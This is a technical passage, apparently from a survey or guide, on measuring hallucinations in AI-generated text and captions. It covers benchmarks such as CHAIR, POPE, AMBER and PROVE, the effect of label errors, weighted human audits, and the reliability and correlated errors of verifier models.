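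On AMBER, the combined method reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 for three models, beating the best single consistency score for each model by 0.08 to 0.19. On PhD, a harder benchmark, it did better than the other methods for two models, but for InstructBLIP it scored only 0.60 and several simpler methods did slightly better.

The classifier also needs labels, and Ezzati and colleagues used about 1,600 answers marked as right or wrong to train it and choose its settings for each model and benchmark. Classifiers trained on PhD worked fairly well on AMBER, where the AUROC dropped by about 0.04 for each model. From AMBER to PhD, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 for Qwen2.5-VL. A developer could therefore reuse a trained classifier on new images but would still need some labelled examples to measure how well it works on them.

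A classifier trained on labelled answers learns how often particular patterns of agreement accompanied errors in those answers, so its output, unlike a raw consistency score, is an estimate of correctness.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers use "confabulation" for different errors. Chauhan uses it for wrong answers that vary from sample to sample and have low probabilities. This usage follows a 2024 paper on semantic entropy by Farquhar, Gal and others, who developed the method to find errors that vary. Confabulations in this sense are the errors that repeated sampling detects best.

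Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for errors that persist. They put each question to a model in many paraphrases, with different instructions and temperature settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If every version produces a wrong answer and the model never says it is unsure, they call the error a confabulation. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the term's meaning can vary even between papers by the same researcher. Ganesh and colleagues avoid the term and use "randomness" for answers that change with the prompt.

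Kim and colleagues' confabulations also differ slightly from self-consistent errors. If a model answers three versions of the Nobel question with Murakami, Ernaux and Can Xue, it is wrong every time, so this could be a confabulation in their sense. It is not a self-consistent error, because the answers differ, and semantic entropy could detect it. A self-consistent error may disappear when someone rewords the question, which would make it a semantic illusion.

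The difference affects how to read a claim that a detector "catches confabulations". A consistency check should catch confabulations as Chauhan defines them, but catching them as Kim and colleagues define them would be a notable achievement, because rewording can't correct those errors.

Kim and colleagues also found a simple way to expose many persistent errors. They first tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions with instructions that asked only for an answer. Confabulations made up 36% of the wrong answers, and in 2% of cases the model said at some point that it was unsure. When they added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell to 4%, and the share of cases in which the model expressed some doubt rose to 32%.

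One uncertain reply among all the versions was enough to change the label, so the models did not necessarily express doubt every time. Still, for most of these persistent errors, asking again with permission to decline would sometimes have produced a warning, while repeating the original question did not. The remaining confabulations were harder to find. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, compared with about a third of confabulations before the new instruction, although results varied widely between detectors.

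## Checking claims against annotated inputs

In the most direct external check, people label the true attributes of each input without using the system's output, and an evaluator compares every claim with those labels. This makes an error that the model repeats every time as easy to find as any other. If a person has labelled a neckline as a deep V, "sweetheart" is wrong however often the model generates it. The result depends on which properties the labels cover and how often the labels are right.

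### Objects and coverage

CHAIR, the oldest of the common checks for image captions, comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. The paper defines the score per object described earlier, written CHAIRᵢ, and a second score that counts whole captions:

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

A captioning model described a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, but added that she was sitting on a bench. There was no bench, so one of the three objects in the caption was hallucinated, giving a CHAIRᵢ score of 0.33. Another model mentioned only the woman and the phone, and its caption scored 0. The caption with the bench still had a higher score on CIDEr (0.87 against 0.54), which measures similarity to captions that people wrote.

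The images came from MSCOCO, a public collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program uses a list of synonyms to find these objects in a generated caption, then looks for each one in both the image's labels and its human-written captions. Neither source is complete, because the labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, and people often leave visible objects out of their captions. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the hallucination rate was too high.

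They also found that training a model to raise its CIDEr score could make hallucination worse. For one model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

CHAIR scores depend on how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second request produced text about 40% longer, and CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

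POPE, an alternative from Li and colleagues, replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The usual version has 500 MSCOCO images and six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects are either picked at random, taken from the most common objects in the collection, or taken from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Li and colleagues added the last two options, which are harder, because models tend to invent common objects. About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO.

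POPE's main score is F1 for the answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right and misses none of the objects that are present, so its F1 is 66.7%. LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions with random objects and scored 68.7%, barely better than always answering "yes" without using the image.

POPE also doesn't check text that a model writes on its own, so it would miss an error like LLaVA-v1.5's, which included a potted plant in a description but answered no when asked whether there was one.

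Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, combined descriptions with yes-or-no questions. Annotators listed all the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background objects such as the floor, along with some attributes and which objects touch each other. Four scores apply to the descriptions:

- CHAIR = 1 − (mentioned objects that are present / all objects mentioned)
- Cover = mentioned objects that are present / all objects present
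- Hal = the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object
- Cog = the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of absent things a model is likely to imagine in that image

Cover matters because a model can improve the other scores by writing less. Yan and colleagues changed AMBER's prompt from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image". One version of InstructBLIP then wrote 10 words on average instead of 105, and its CHAIR score fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

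In Wang and colleagues' results, Qwen-VL scored better than GPT-4V on Hal (23.6% against 30.7%), but it mentioned only 49% of the objects present, compared with 67% for GPT-4V, and a slightly larger share of the objects it mentioned were wrong. AMBER's overall score, ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), leaves out Cover, so a model can gain by saying less. Evaluators therefore need to read Cover separately. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?*, which tests a new method on POPE, CHAIR and AMBER.

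AMBER tests attributes only through its questions, so its scores for descriptions still miss a wrong colour or neckline. The program ignores nouns that aren't on AMBER's list of objects. This removes words such as "distance", but it would also hide any unlisted object that a description invents.

### True details that the annotators left out

Checking more kinds of claim requires fuller annotations, and a true claim can look false if the annotators didn't mention what it describes. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how many puppies are in a picture and correctly answers that there are four labradoodle puppies. A judge that had only a short caption, which didn't mention the breed, gave the answer one point out of five.

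Their benchmark, PROVE, starts from much longer human-written descriptions, averaging 136 words per image. A language model converts each description into a scene graph, a structured list of objects, attributes and relations with about 41 entries on average. One entry might record that the puppies' breed is labradoodle.

Another language model writes questions and answers about each image, with a short program that looks up each answer in the graph. PROVE discards a question if its program fails or returns a different answer. After further filtering, 10,600 questions remain. In a human check of 170 of them, 98.2% of the answers were correct. The programs check only the benchmark's own questions and answers. Scoring a model's response takes a separate comparison, in which a language model breaks the response into entries of the same kind:

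Helpfulness = entries of the correct answer found in the response / entries of the correct answer

Truthfulness = response entries supported by the graph or the image / all response entries

The helpfulness score excludes anything already stated in the question. For truthfulness, a vision model checks claims against the image itself, since even a long description omits things. This avoids some false alarms but also misses some errors. The truthfulness score was on average 11% higher than human ratings. Without the vision model, it was 15% lower, and its correlation with them fell from 0.57 to 0.39.

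The 12 models that Prabhu and colleagues tested had truthfulness scores between 82.2 and 87.3. This spread is smaller than the score's average error, so the ranking is reliable only if the error is about the same for every model. The scores still suggest a trade-off between completeness and truthfulness, as AMBER's do. GPT-4o was the most helpful model, while a small version of LLaVA-1.5 gave less complete answers and was slightly more truthful.

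PROVE can also be too lenient about attributes, because it compares entries by similarity of meaning, and different values of one attribute can be quite similar. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described the grey bricks at the bottom of a wall as white, and its response got a truthfulness score of 86.4. A sweetheart neckline and a V-neck might be just as hard to tell apart this way, so a check on dresses should compare the values exactly, with a list of accepted synonyms.

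Another solution is to make the annotations more complete. For *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), experts edited 6,500 captions drafted by GPT-4o. They removed errors and added missing objects until each caption covered at least 80% of the objects in the image. Editing is often faster than writing from scratch, but an editor may overlook mistakes in the draft. Labels made this way are also less independent of the model that wrote the drafts.

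### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all the images in POPE. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Of the questions labelled "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous. Some of these errors occurred because the annotators had missed people in the background.

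Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions, and scored 17 models again. The ranking by average F1 changed considerably:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | Rank on POPE | Rank with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 11 | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |

The original labels favoured models that often answer "yes". In one image, a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle, so a model that correctly said there was no motorcycle lost a point, and a model that made the same mistake as the label gained one.

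Yan and colleagues separately checked a sample of POPE's items and judged 84% valid. Neuhaus and Hein's figures imply about 85%, since half the questions have the answer "yes". Yan and colleagues also found that POPE's scores correlated at 0.96 with human judgements of the same models. This is compatible with the changes in the table because Yan and colleagues' models differed widely in quality, while Neuhaus and Hein's were all within five points of each other on the original labels. Label errors of this size can easily reverse the order of two good models, though they may have little effect on a comparison between a good model and a bad one.

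The earlier inequality |p − i| ≤ e ≤ p + i applies here too, with labels in place of predictions. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a text contradicts 7% of them, its real error rate is between 2% and 12%. As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes. In *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on faster image-reading agents, 234 answers were wrong according to POPE's labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

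Average scores can hide the effects of correcting labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong. On one group of its images, correcting the labels raised a model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. But 26% of the model's recorded errors were actually correct answers, and 13% of its recorded successes were errors.

Label errors also spread when researchers reuse a dataset. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows that selecting images that models get wrong tends to pick out mislabelled ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that about 12% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, are wrong, and that the error rate is 1.7 to 5.8 times as high in benchmarks derived from it. Many hallucination benchmarks reuse MSCOCO, which supplies images for 14 of the 27 image-to-text benchmarks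 that Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) list in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*. Several benchmarks on which a model does well may therefore share the same label errors.

New labels can be much more accurate. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of captions for testing hallucination detectors, reports checking 539 of its labelled sentences and judging 97% of the labels correct.

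Even imperfect labels are usually better to check against than a system's own predictions, because human annotators and models often make different mistakes, such as misreading different necklines. This advantage shrinks if the system learned from the same labels. Singh's system learned from the shop's attribute data, so if the shop regularly described georgette as silk, the system would learn to do the same, and a check against the shop's labels would miss the error.

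Even careful annotators can struggle to identify a fabric from a photograph alone. Adding more annotators may produce agreement on the most likely guess. Annotators need the option to answer "can't tell", and the evaluator has to decide how to count those claims. Neuhaus and Hein removed ambiguous cases, which makes the scores less noisy but leaves some claims unchecked. An evaluator could instead count a claim as a hallucination whenever the image doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.

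### Hallucinations written by people

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. Their dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Annotators marked the false or unsupported words in each answer and gave each error one of five labels: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or other. They did not mark a guess as an error if the answer hedged it with a phrase such as "it looks like".

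SHEEP tests hallucination detectors, so it needs many errors. Random samples of model output contained few errors, and some kinds were rare. Such samples also go out of date as models change. Mickus and colleagues therefore asked people to write 400 answers with deliberate mistakes, spread across the different kinds of error. Machine translation with human correction turned these into 1,600 answers, and the other 18,400 came from five models.

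Annotators agreed with each other most on the human-written answers and least on the random samples. Clearer labels make the human-written answers a better test, but the errors in them may also be easier to detect than a model's own. Most of these answers contained exactly one error, which the writer had chosen to fit a category.

Annotators find it easier to agree that an answer is wrong than to agree on which words are wrong. In one example, a model described a black sheep as grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as invented, but one marked four short passages, another two longer ones, and the third the whole answer. Their annotations would give the same hallucination rate per answer but very different rates per word.

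This kind of annotation is expensive. Mickus and colleagues had three people judge each answer, for a total of about 60,000 judgements, and paid them about €15 an hour. If each judgement took one minute, the pay alone would be about €15,000.

### When the facts are already in a database

Sometimes the input needs no labeling because the facts are already recorded. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes AI Realtor, a system that writes property listings from recorded data about each home. It predicts which features are worth promoting and adapts the text to the buyer's preferences. Yang tested the listings for hallucinations with automatic and human checks, and reports that they were at least as accurate as listings written by human experts.

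Predictions have a different role here than in Singh's system. If the record gives three bedrooms and the listing gives four, the listing contradicts a fact that somebody established by looking at the home. If the system wrongly predicts that buyers will care about the balcony, the listing may be less persuasive, but it is still true that the home has a balcony. In Singh's system, the text states a predicted neckline, and the metric checks the text against that same prediction.

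A clothing shop could get a garment's fabric from the manufacturer, include it in the prompt, and check the generated description against it. This works only for recorded facts. A record of a flat's bedrooms and floor area can't confirm that the flat is quiet or sunny, and records can also contain mistakes.

### Adding a small audit to a cheap check

A developer with thousands of unlabelled photographs can't annotate all of them, but can run an internal check on every text and have people examine a random sample. Suppose a system has written 10,000 descriptions, and the internal check flags 7% of them for contradicting a predicted attribute. Auditors then check 100 flagged and 200 passed descriptions against reliable information about the garments. They count a description as wrong if it contains any false claim.

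| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions | 700 | 9,300 |
| Audited at random | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong in the audit | 60 (60%) | 50 (25%) |
| Estimated total wrong | 420 | 2,325 |

To estimate the overall error rate, the developer weights each group by its share of all descriptions:

0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.25 = 27.5%

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.07² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.93² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 5.6 percentage points

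so the real rate is probably between about 22% and 33%. The internal check was somewhat useful in this example, because flagged descriptions were wrong more than twice as often as passed ones. But about 85% of the wrong descriptions had passed.

Auditing only the flagged descriptions would miss all of these. The developer would find that 60% of the flags were justified, fix about 420 descriptions, and perhaps conclude that only 4.2% had been wrong. The real error rate would still be about 23% after the fixes. Checking the flagged texts can be enough to compare two versions of a system that share their predictions, as explained earlier, but it can't show how often either version is wrong.

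The weights matter because the audit deliberately over-represents flagged descriptions. Without them, the developer would calculate an error rate of 37% (110 errors in 300 descriptions). *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses 900 human-labelled answers, with roughly equal numbers from three sets of questions. The hallucination rate was 72.3% on one set and about 30% on each of the others, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix. The paper therefore uses the answers to compare labelling methods, not to estimate how common hallucinations are.

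How to divide the audit depends on what the developer wants to measure. A simple random sample of 300 descriptions would have given a slightly smaller margin for the overall rate, about 5 points, but it would have included only about 21 flagged descriptions, too few to estimate how reliable the flags are. Auditing 100 flagged descriptions reduces the margin for the flags' reliability from about 21 points to 10. To halve the margin for the overall rate, the developer would need about four times as many audited descriptions, most of them from the passed group.

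Even if the audit had found no errors in the 200 passed descriptions it checked, the error rate among all passed descriptions could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by 200, at 95% confidence), or some 140 descriptions.

All these margins cover only sampling error and assume that the auditors are right. Auditors shouldn't know which descriptions the check flagged, since this could influence their judgments, and a second person should judge some of the same texts to show how often people disagree. The human evaluation that Singh proposed could follow this design, but to check claims about fabric, his annotators would need the supplier's record or the garment itself. Otherwise, they would be guessing from the same photograph as the model.

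## Checking claims with a second model

Having people check every claim is expensive, so evaluators often use a second model, called a verifier. They split the text into claims, give the verifier each claim with the original input, and count the claims it marks as unsupported. This method works on photographs that nobody has labelled. But the verifier also makes mistakes, and it may share some of them with the generator (the model that wrote the text).

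### Splitting a text and checking the pieces

An early check of this kind for answers about images comes from Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*. It has three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the answer at punctuation marks and separates descriptions of the image from analysis. "A man is ironing clothes on the back of a car" is a description. "This is not a typical place to iron" is analysis, and the check skips it.
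2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptions into atomic facts, each stating one thing, such as an object, a colour, a count or a relation.
3. A model trained to judge whether an image supports a sentence accepts or rejects each fact.

The score is the share of facts that the verifier accepts. In one example, a model wrongly wrote that a man was standing on the front of a car. The other four facts in its answer were right (there was a man, there were clothes and a car, and the man was ironing), so the answer scored 80%.

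Jing and colleagues tested seven verifiers, which agreed with human annotators on 67% to 85% of the atomic facts. Even a verifier that is 85% accurate raises many false alarms when most claims are true. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and the verifier correctly judges 85% of both the false and the true claims, it flags 170 false claims and 120 true ones. The measured hallucination rate is 29% instead of 20%, and about four in ten flags are wrong.

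Newer verifiers are better, but newer generators make errors that are harder to find. *HalDec-Bench* contains about 104,000 sentences that people labelled as correct or incorrect descriptions of an image. Twenty-one detectors scored how well each sentence matched its image. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) of four of them.

| Detector | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | Average for eight caption writers |
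|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

ShareGPT, an older model, made errors in about 27% of its sentences, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. The stronger models' remaining errors tend to be subtle. The detectors were especially weak at catching wrong counts and errors about which way something faces. They also gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct.

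Tests with artificial errors can make a verifier look better than it is. GPT-5-mini reached 0.95 on FOIL, a set of captions with errors inserted by a program, but only 0.70 on GPT-4o's captions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that developers should test a verifier on errors from the generator it will check, since it may do well on random errors but miss the ones this generator tends to make.

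A verifier with a modest AUROC can still be useful for selecting text. When the smaller version of Llama 4 scored GPT-4o's sentences, its AUROC was 0.68, but only 5% of the sentences it rated in the top fifth were wrong.

A verifier can also flag a real error for the wrong reason. Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026), in *GAVEL*, asked models to explain caption errors and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. GPT-5's explanations averaged 70 out of 100, as graded by GPT-5 itself. Its boxes met even the loosest standard for overlap with the annotators' boxes in only 34% of cases. An editor should look at the image before accepting the verifier's correction.

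Verifiers do better when the evidence is text. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether research reports and records of coding sessions met specific requirements. The best model for each task reached 94.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet requirements) on reports and 89.4% on coding. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the same final labels.

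### What makes the check external

A second model provides an external check only if it receives the original input and its errors don't coincide with the generator's.

If a verifier receives only a listing and the system's predicted attributes, it will pass any wrong prediction that matches the listing, just as Singh's metric does. A check of factual text has the same weakness if it uses no outside source. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, turn the key facts in a text into questions and ask a model to answer them from memory. In their example, a text gives the years of Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. The model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch reveals the error. This is an internal check if the generator answers the questions, but if a different model answers them, it measures whether the two models' memories agree.

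A verifier can also receive the image without using it properly. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models check answers to medical questions, then replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. The verifiers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. Changing the image therefore affected some verdicts, but it led verifiers to stop accepting wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

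Errors shared by the generator and the verifier can make the measured hallucination rate too low. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and the verifier makes the same mistake on half of those. It passes at least 100 false claims, or 10% of all claims, and may pass more because of other errors. If it makes no other mistakes, it flags the remaining 100 false claims, so the measured hallucination rate is 10% when the real one is 20%, and one in nine of the claims that pass is false.

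Using the same model to generate and verify text makes shared errors more likely. Jin and colleagues found that six models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers also had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

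Even when the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the original errors. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower visual question. Their method finds a rival answer, works out what visible detail would distinguish the two, and has the model report that detail without seeing either answer. For the dress, the question might be whether the neckline comes to a single point or has two curves. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that re-solved the question independently. These models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

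*HalDec-Bench* shows the same tendency in a larger model. The smaller version of Llama 4 averaged 0.71 across all caption writers but only 0.60 on Llama 4's own captions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.83 on those captions, so the errors were detectable. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.54 on its own captions, but this is weaker evidence because no detector scored above 0.62 on them.

A different model usually checks answers better than the model that wrote them, though it may also be a stronger model. *PROVE* (2026), a detection method for medical image questions that shares its name with the scene-graph benchmark described earlier, reached an AUROC of 0.82 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 0.73 when each model checked its own. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.80 on its own answers, while the other models reached only about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability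 rather than its independence.

### How often models make the same errors

Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and the Llama model is much larger. Llama also answered without seeing Qwen's answers. If shown Qwen's wrong answer, it might accept that answer more often than it would have produced it.

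Other measurements, however, suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

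These figures can both be right, because they have different denominators. Kim, Garg and colleagues use the questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues use the questions that one model got wrong. Suppose a verifier correctly answers 80% of the questions the generator gets wrong, and gives the generator's wrong answer on half of the rest. It repeats only 10% of the generator's errors, even though the two models give the same answer half the time when both are wrong. For someone choosing a verifier, the share of the generator's errors that the verifier repeats matters more.

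That share can rise as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers. Choosing a verifier from another company does not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

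How many errors two models share depends on how accurate they are as well as how similar they are. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. The share that both accept is

a₁a₂ + ρ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%.

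Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between probes on models from the same family and 0.26 between probes on models from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have these correlations, the share of false claims that both accept would be 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.2% for models from different families. Keeping the same family and correlation but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower the share to 6.3%, so choosing a more accurate second model can help more than choosing one from a different family.

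Their measurements fit this. The rate of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8% for pairs within a family to 8.9% for pairs across families, but with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer should measure the pair they plan to use. On average, disagreement with a second probe exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

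Adding more verifiers brings less independence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is much like checking a claim against a source. The standard formula for the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation of their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are reasonable readings.

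A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best of them was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that questions all 67 models tested got wrong were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common in open-ended maths, code and science as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. When the science questions were multiple-choice, there were almost none that every model got wrong, perhaps because some models guessed correctly.

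Combining verdicts helps on some tasks. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made verification more reliable, though with diminishing returns. Combining two detectors also helped on most captions in *HalDec-Bench*. Averaging the scores of GPT-5-mini and the smaller Llama 4 raised the AUROC on ShareGPT's captions from 0.82 to 0.86, but the combined AUROC on Gemini 3 Pro's captions was only 0.58.

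### Using a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues used the low overlap between Qwen's and Llama's repeated errors to build a better detector, the cross-model probe. It gives the generator's question and answer to a verifier, which writes nothing. A small network trained on answers labelled right or wrong then reads the verifier's activations and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The final score combines this estimate with one from a similar probe on the generator:

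score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × verifier's probe

Tan and colleagues chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by testing different values on labelled validation data.

The second model helped with every generator tested. It raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions. Across four generators and two sets of questions, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on one kind and tested on the other.

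Much of this gain may again come from using a stronger model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the generator's probe alone scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and the two combined scored only slightly higher, at 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which ignores the generator's activations. That verifier scored 0.869 even though it belongs to the same model family as the generator. Small verifiers gained more from the combination. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.813 alone and 0.845 when combined with the generator's probe.

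The method requires access to the verifier's activations, which companies rarely provide for their best models. It also requires enough labelled answers to train the probes, so it reduces human checking without replacing it. Gorbett and colleagues trained a similar detector to find false claims that two models both accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones, so a developer who moves to a new subject would need new labels, at least to test the detector.

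Scores that need no labelled answers are less dependable. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests a score based on one model's uncertainty about another model's answers. When Mistral 7B checked OLMo 7B, the score's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Llama 3 8B checked Qwen 7B, it was only 0.63, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty. Mistral was far more accurate than OLMo (66% against 39%), while Llama was only slightly more accurate than Qwen.

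### When the verifier is wrong

Automatic metrics often disagree with people and with each other. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on dialogue and question answering. Only GPT-4 agreed fairly consistently with human labels, with an average F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.74 to 0.83 on one collection of conversations but about 0.5 on another benchmark, no better than guessing. Some metrics labelled every answer a hallucination, so they appeared accurate on datasets where most answers were hallucinations. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any verifier can mislabel true claims in this way, so evaluators should report its accuracy on true and false claims separately.

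In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, the verifier, split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of retrieving passages, then examined for themselves every claim that the verifier had initially flagged as contradicting the guidelines. Many flags concerned the same claim, so the table counts both flags and distinct claims.

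| Finding | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error (the claim agreed with the guidelines) | 235 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| Correct for a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Only 47% of the flags were true hallucinations, so counting every flag as a hallucination would roughly double the total. The verifier had the right kind of evidence, but it had to decide from five short passages whether a threshold or recommendation applied to the patients in question. A doctor confirmed all the true hallucinations but did not review the other categories in the same way, so the claims that the researchers called correct may include a few real errors.

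Wrong rejections also caused new errors, because the system rewrote whatever the verifier rejected. Of the 75 distinct claims the verifier wrongly rejected, the system rewrote 15 into false ones.

The verifier missed errors too. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. One gave the threshold for a fast atrial heart rate as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. After weighting the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The verifier correctly flagged 284 hallucinations, which suggests that it caught only about 40% of the errors. The estimate rests on five mistakes, so the share it caught could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

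This changes the meaning of the study's most favourable result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. The figure counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end and leaves out false claims the verifier accepted, most of which probably remained in the answers.

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the same claims and passages as a second verifier. It agreed with 234 of the 284 correct flags but also repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 errors. Keeping only the flags on which both models agreed would raise the share of true hallucinations from 47% to 61%, but would lose 50 of them. GPT-5.4 was a different model from the first verifier, but it had also written the original answers.

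GPT-5.4's disagreements were still useful for deciding which claims people should check. Among the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, 3 of the 11 it had disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

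## Changing the input and planting known errors

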